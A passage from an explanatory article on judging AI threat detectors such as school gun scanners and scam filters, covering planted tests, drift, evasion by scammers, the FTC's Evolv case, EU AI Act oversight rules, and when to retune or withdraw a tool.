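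Planted tests work even when real threats almost never occur. After telling the police, school staff could carry a replica gun past every camera while the building is empty. This would reveal blind spots like the one Omnilert described at Antioch. If the software detected the replica in all 30 of 30 independent tests, the school could be 95% confident that the miss rate was below about 10% for guns carried that way, but the tests wouldn't cover a gun in a bag.

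The school could also test the chain of decisions by sending a practice alert, cancelling it and seeing whether anyone still tries to call the police. At Kenwood, such a drill might have exposed the problem before a real alert did.

### When threats change

A tool can get worse without any change to the software. This is known as drift, and it can come from a change in the base rate, in the harmless cases or in the threats themselves. Alert records alone can't always distinguish these. The table shows the sensitive setting from the message example before and after two different changes:

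| | Original | A third fewer scams | Scammers evade the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams in 10,000 messages | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Hits | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms | 495 | 497 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 15% | 11% | 11% |
| Misses | 10 | 7 | 40 |

In both cases, the tool raises about 5% fewer alerts, and 11% of the alerts it does raise are real. A manager who looked only at alerts couldn't tell good news from a fourfold increase in misses. Estimating the number of misses would show which had happened.

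Running the tool on the same test cases every month also helps to find the cause of a drop in performance. If it does worse on them than before, a software update or a changed setting is probably responsible. If it does as well as before on these cases but misses new ones, the threats have changed.

Unlike tumours, scammers change in response to the tools used to detect them. Spammers have misspelled the words that filters look for, padded messages with harmless text and put their message in images. Phishers have put links in QR codes to get past tools that read only text links, and built websites that show automated scanners a harmless page. Scammers also move conversations to another app, where the first app's detector can't read them.

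Medical evidence is a poor guide to how long a scam detector will stay accurate. Retraining the detector only on messages it has flagged won't keep it accurate, because those messages leave out the attacks it misses. Developers also need victims' reports and the scams found in samples of unflagged messages.

### Marketing claims and oversight rules

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Evolv in November 2024, accusing the company of falsely claiming that its weapon scanner could detect all weapons and was more accurate than a metal detector, Musa reports. The FTC gave the example of a school district in Utica, New York, where the scanner missed a knife used to stab a student in 2022. The district then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which doubled the false alarm rate, according to Gizmodo's account of the complaint. The school later stopped using the scanner,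 according to *Tech & Society*, which cites the BBC.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to change its marketing. It offered 65 districts the chance to end their contracts early, and five asked to do so, Blad reports. This is weak evidence that the other 60 were satisfied. A district that hasn't measured missed threats has little basis for deciding, and an administrator who removes a scanner may fear being blamed if a shooting follows.

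The case was about what the company told buyers, so districts still have to find out how well a scanner works in their own buildings. Blad notes that no federal agency tracks the use of AI weapon detectors, even though lawmakers in at least three states have proposed requiring weapon detection at school entrances.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule their output and stop them. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A police face search would probably count as high-risk, while a scam warning on a phone probably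 wouldn't.

An organisation that wants to know whether its oversight works has to test it. Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to make oversight work. In the phishing triage trial, analysts knew the tool's error rate and still accepted many of its wrong clearances. The power to overrule the tool isn't enough either, since the staff in Baltimore County had that power and used it.

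### When to retune, restrict or withdraw a tool

It is best to agree before launch on the conditions for changing or removing a tool, when nobody has yet had to defend it in public.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The tool still separates threats from harmless cases well, but raises too many or too few alerts for the cost ratio or the staff available | Retune the threshold |
| The tool works for some threats, places or groups but not for others | Restrict it to where it works |
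| People act on cancelled alerts, or can't check alerts in time | Suspend the harmful response until a new procedure passes a drill |
| No available threshold does better than having no tool, or than a cheaper alternative | Withdraw it |
| The operator can't get the data needed to judge it | Set a deadline for getting the data, then withdraw it |

In a 2023 report on ZeroEyes, another gun detection company, evaluators at a US government laboratory complained that the company hadn't given them data on its accuracy, according to Gizmodo. A buyer can require this data in the contract.

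The evidence needed also depends on the type of failure. One armed response to a cancelled alert is enough to show that the procedure is unsafe, whereas the hit rate is hard to estimate from one missed weapon. A miss should still prompt a check for similar ones.

A gun detector may run for years without a real gun coming into view, so neither a lack of finds nor a lack of shootings shows whether it works. The decision to keep it has to rest on planted tests, the harm from false alarms and what else the money could buy. Baltimore County's contract with Omnilert costs $2.6 million over three years, or about $5,000 per school per year, based on the figure of 165 schools in the students' complaint. That would pay for very little extra staff, so the harm from false alarms may well matter more than the price.

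A district can drop an AI screening tool more easily if its old safeguards are still in place. Hempfield will get a refund and had kept its walk-through detectors, which it was already extending to its elementary schools in September 2026, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). A district that had replaced its older detectors with the AI tool would have had to choose between a tool it didn't trust and no screening.
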